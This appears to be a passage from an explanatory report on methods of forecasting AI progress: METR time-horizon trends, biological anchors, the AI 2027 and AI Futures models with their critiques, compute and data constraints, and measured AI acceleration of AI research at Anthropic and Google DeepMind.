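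Equal steps on METR's scale are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

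This may explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023, but not why growth stayed fast in 2025, when horizons rose from one hour to more than five. METR's new tasks did make growth look faster, though. Horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old task set and every 131 days on the new one, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5.

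### Tests and useful work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success. The people it times also know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An experienced employee might finish it much sooner. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

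Companies have started to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents help its researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. But they failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

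Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such figures to argue that the trend charts are badly misleading. Naam converted the Epoch index into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times the roughly 12-minute horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 177 times the roughly 9-minute horizon on Google's. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gaps fell to factors of 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts implied.

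These ratios probably exaggerate a real gap. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another index and falls in a range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to flawed tasks. If more than one in five internal requests were impossible as stated, no model could reach 80% at any task length. The gap looks much smaller at a 50% standard, because OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The 80% figure is still more relevant to a manager who needs reliable work.

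Epoch AI found a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

Trends are hardest to measure on tasks that require judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America still reports that the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. This suggests that judgement is improving too, but a few verbal grades are not enough to fit a curve. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

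### Computing and spending

These models use time as a stand-in for the causes of progress. Companies have been spending more each year on computing, and extending either line means assuming that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same pace. Energy forecasters face the same choice of whether to use time, as in Moore's law, or production, as in Wright's law.

Suppose a model's horizon is proportional to some power k of the computing used to develop it, and computing grows at a continuous rate g. The doubling time is then

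T = ln 2 / (kg).

If computing grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon must double 3.8 more times to reach a working month. Counting from February 2026, that takes 15 months, until May 2027, if each doubling takes four months, and until August 2028 if each takes eight. A forecaster can't predict such a slowdown from a chart of past horizons, and so needs a separate estimate of future computing supply.

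Some of the recent speed may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Companies could increase the computing used for it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it takes up a large share, that computing can grow only as fast as the total. But AI systems now do part of the research, which could keep progress fast even if spending slows.

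## How do bottom-up forecasts of AI work, and how have they done?

Bottom-up forecasts of AI estimate the ingredients of progress, such as computing, data and research labour, or the steps left before AI systems can do a given job. Most of the forecasts that can be checked so far underestimated the pace of progress, although several company leaders overestimated it. The component models all include trends, and the dates they predict depend heavily on a few inputs that the forecasters had to guess.

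### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train such a system, which happens when

spending × computing per dollar ≥ computing required.

Spending and computing per dollar rise over time, and better algorithms reduce the computing required.

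Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used biology to make six estimates, or anchors, of the computing required. The lowest was the computing a brain does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At perhaps 10^15 operations a second, that comes to 10^24 operations. The highest, about 10^41, was all the computing that animals' nervous systems had done over the course of evolution. The other four were mostly based on training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra weighted the anchors by judgement.

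The other inputs were mainly trends. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. Before spending reaches the ceiling, these rates add up to about

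1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year.

If the computing requirement is a million times what anyone can afford today, meeting it will take 20 doublings, or about 15 years. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement changes the date by only about eight years. But the lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 powers of ten, which moves the date by more than four decades.

Cotra's median date was 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040. One of the trend inputs, the rate of algorithmic progress, had been much too slow. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the computing needed for language models about every eight months. At that rate, the total is 2.4 doublings a year and the 15-year wait falls to about eight years.

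A later model by the researcher Tom Davidson used the same anchors and added the effect of AI on AI research. It originally predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. Updating its data on computing and algorithms moved the forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The update does not test the anchors, because nobody yet knows how much computing AGI requires.

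Forecasters had compared computers with brains long before 2020. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and the future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Moravec's first date was wrong and it is too early to judge the others, but all three forecasters took the possibility of AGI seriously when few contemporaries did.

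### The AI 2027 model and its critic

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), whose first author had worked at OpenAI, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman. The scenario used 2027 because the forecasters considered it the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

The accompanying timeline model forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that could match a company's best programmer, work about 30 times as fast and run as many copies. One version extended METR's time-horizon trend to the task length the forecasters thought such a coder would need. The other estimated when AI systems would master a set of research-engineering problems, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap between those problems and real work. Both versions allowed for AI speeding up research.

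The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T(1 − 0.9^n).

The total never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. Growing from an hour to a working month takes 27 months on this curve, compared with 37 months if every doubling takes five months.

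In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. The main objection was that this curve largely determined the result but had no data to support it. The curve fits even infinitely many doublings into 50 months, so the model predicts a superhuman coder within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is today. The critic also objected that the forecasters had used their judgement, instead of the curve they had fitted, to choose when AI would master the research problems. Another objection was that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical results.

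Eli Lifland, the model's main developer, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the graph was misleading and the particular curve fairly arbitrary, dropped one argument for the accelerating trend, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But he defended the idea behind the curve, arguing that an AI that can do century-long tasks probably needs little further improvement to do thousand-year ones, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day ones may be hard. He also argued that a forecaster who leaves out an important factor for lack of data is still making an assumption about it, and that superhuman coders by 2027 would remain a serious possibility, at more than 10%, even without the accelerating curve.

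The critic was right that the model gave a false impression of precision. Its dates were more a structured statement of the forecasters' opinions than a measurement, and Lifland accepted that readers could have gotten the wrong idea. The opinions could still be right, and the critic offered no better-tested model.

### The AI Futures Model

The same group replaced the model in December 2025. The new AI Futures Model first predicts when an *automated coder* will arrive, which could replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best human researchers at *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Finally, it estimates how fast AI would improve once it no longer needed human researchers.

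| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon so far | Trend in METR's measurements |
| Future computing and research staff | Past growth, with an expected slowdown |
| Time horizon needed to replace programmers | Judgement |
| Whether successive doublings get easier | Judgement, based on a theoretical argument |
| How fast research taste improves | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other skills |

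The forecast date depends heavily on these judgements. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model predicted the automated coder in 2029. Replacing the accelerating curve with an ordinary exponential moved the date to 2034, and then using the faster recent doubling time of about four months brought it forward to 2030.

With Lifland's settings, the median path reached the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than in the old model. Lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that point accounted for about two of the five years. In the old model, software improvements never became harder to find, an assumption its developers had not noticed, and the model also contained a programming error. Slower growth in computing and staff, limits on computing for experiments, and updated estimates of other inputs added about a year each. The developers said these corrections had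 changed their views more than new evidence about AI had.

Both forecasters then set their own dates later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes they hadn't found. Lifland moved from late 2030 to mid-2032 and Kokotajlo from 2029 to 2030. New evidence soon favored earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 by April 2026. By August it was November 2027.

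In August the group also added a method that does not need a time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, must reach U, and uplift minus one doubles every T months, the wait is

T × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

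Kokotajlo estimated 2 for today, 20 for the automated coder and five months per doubling. These estimates give 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

The estimate of 2 is a compromise between very different figures. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 4 times as fast. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

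Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the three methods differ only in how they estimate the progress an automated coder requires. They share the rest of the model, so its errors affect all three forecasts. The forecasters also still disagreed, with medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

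The group also graded the AI 2027 scenario itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The August estimate was 70% to 90%. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), had found events only a month behind the scenario, but it covered just the first few months, when the predictions were easiest. In February, the group itself estimated that AI's speed-up of research was far below the average, at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

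### Will power, chips and data run out?

In another kind of bottom-up forecast, researchers start with a trend and estimate whether suppliers can deliver what it requires. Epoch AI did this in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by then.

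| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts across linked data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million, measured in Nvidia H100s | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Network delay | Time lost passing data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

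Epoch AI's 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that training compute could probably keep growing at its recent rate until 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. Power and chips looked like the tightest limits.

The scarcest of these components sets the limit, so they can't simply be added together. If each of four constraints independently has an 80% chance of leaving enough room, the chance that all four do is only 41% (0.8⁴). Unlike in a sum, correlation can improve the odds here. If the same wave of investment would loosen all four constraints together, the joint chance could be as high as 80%.

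Training compute was growing on schedule in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, which is what fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 implies. Power supply was growing faster than the low end of the forecast. The forecast range for the largest single sites was 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, but by late 2025 Epoch AI was projecting that several American sites would reach a gigawatt during 2026. The harder part of the test is still to come, because the training run projected for 2030 would take 400 times as many operations as Grok 4's.

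Predictions that training text would run out have done worse. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated that language models would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. They had at first counted mainly books, papers and similar sources, but developers found that carefully filtered web pages worked as well, and that a model could usefully train on the same text several times.

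Companies no longer publish how much text they use, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how close they are to the limit. But AI capabilities kept growing quickly through 2026, partly because developers turned to reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs new text. The 2022 estimate was conditional on developers continuing to use data in the same way, just as the early limits for optical lithography assumed that methods would not change. A shortage could still slow progress, which is partly why Lifland moved the December 2025 forecast later.

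### What the specialists expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked two groups to forecast AI progress: specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. They argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared their forecasts with results on three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows how likely each group had thought it was that progress would be at least as fast as it was.

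| Test | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the Olympiad's six problems, enough for a gold medal. The specialists' median date had been 2030 and the superforecasters' 2035.

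The specialists did better on all four questions but still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Four questions about the same technology are weak evidence about expertise in general, because one mistaken belief about the pace of AI would distort all four answers. Over all the tournament's resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The forecasts also relied on judgement, and most participants did not build a component model.

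AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task also shifted quickly, from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey, as Sarma and colleagues report. In the 2023 survey, a separate group of researchers gave a median date of 2116 for when all human jobs would be fully automatable. The two questions are not identical, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain if both groups had worked through the steps involved.

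Even a close observer of AI can quickly fall behind. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. Cotra then wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 12 hours to about 68 in that time. METR's tasks became too easy to test the new forecast.

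Cotra forecast above the trend for a bottom-up reason. A one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, is hard to divide, but a project that takes a person a year usually consists of many shorter pieces. If AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide the work among themselves, they may be able to keep going on much larger projects. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because writing instructions precise enough for workers who do not know the whole project can itself take months.

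In January Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026. Other forecasters thought that was high, and Cotra came to agree, but then Opus 4.6 made it seem reasonable again. But by August, Anthropic had found no measured area of its research that ran without people.

Specialists have also erred in the other direction. Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought it plausible that AI would reach a horizon of eight hours by August, but the best model that month managed a little over two. In 2026 the same forecaster's error was an underestimate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's horizon on software tasks whose results are easy to check was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The forecaster had expected it to be about four times longer.

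### Predictions by laboratory leaders

Heads of AI companies know about models that outsiders have not seen, but they also need to impress investors and recruits. The table gives some of their dated predictions.

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and within two years | Too early |
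| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change companies' output | Too vague to score |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Too early for the industry |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | AGI within five years | Open |

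Musk's prediction is hard to test exactly, but at the end of 2025 the best model measured still failed about half the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Amodei may have been describing what was about to happen inside Anthropic, where programmers adopted AI much faster than elsewhere, but his statement was about code in general.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is demanding, because Amodei has described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this prediction into a testable claim, works out the intermediate progress it would require and judges it unlikely to come true. It also gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date.

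We can't estimate a success rate from a few memorable statements, for the same reasons that apply to any collection of famous forecasts. But the three whose deadlines have passed suggest that leaders' short-term claims need checking, even though outside experts underestimated progress over the same period.

Some dates that sound like forecasts are targets. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might fail. A forecaster can learn from these targets what the company will spend money on, but much less about what it thinks will happen. Without an agreed test for an "intern", nobody can say clearly whether OpenAI met the first target.

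### When AI speeds up AI research

A trend fitted to the past includes whatever help AI gave researchers then. If that help is now growing, extrapolating the trend will underestimate future progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers themselves would have to work to double the pace of progress.

Progress comes from more computing and from better algorithms. Suppose each supplies half of it. If computing keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. But researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

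speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment computing).

Making algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast with the same computing takes 6 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra widens the range to 4 to 9 to allow for more uncertainty, then raises the central guess to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

METR found that something like this doubling may have happened at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that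 faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a bottom-up estimate of the share of its AI research and development that AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Its model Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation from 0 to 5. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

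Because one model rated every category, the same misjudgement could affect them all, and a larger sample would not remove it. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If AI led 26% of researchers' working time and cut that time to zero, but the rest took as long as before, the work would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. A tenfold increase in labour would therefore have to come mostly from the work that people and Claude do together. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate, but an earlier METR study found that programmers overestimated how much AI was helping them.

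By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its AI progress in October 2026, in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

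Both statements can be true. AI could help a company release models more often without increasing each year's gain in capability. It could also be making up for ideas getting harder to find, so that the index rises steadily but would have slowed without AI. Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview about a run of successful products and gave no measurement, so the October report is better evidence about the pace. Anthropic and Google may also differ, since they measured different models with different indexes.

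The METR estimate surprised the AI Futures group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that it implies AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They now expect an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029.

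Their new forecast combines several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress, or the rise in Anthropic's automation levels, gives dates in the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The group also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth in AI's contribution.

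Most of these dates depend on evidence from one company, much of it redacted. METR obtained an acceleration of 1.4 with all developers' models. If that is the true figure and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3. That would be much less surprising, and the runs that match it would give a later date.
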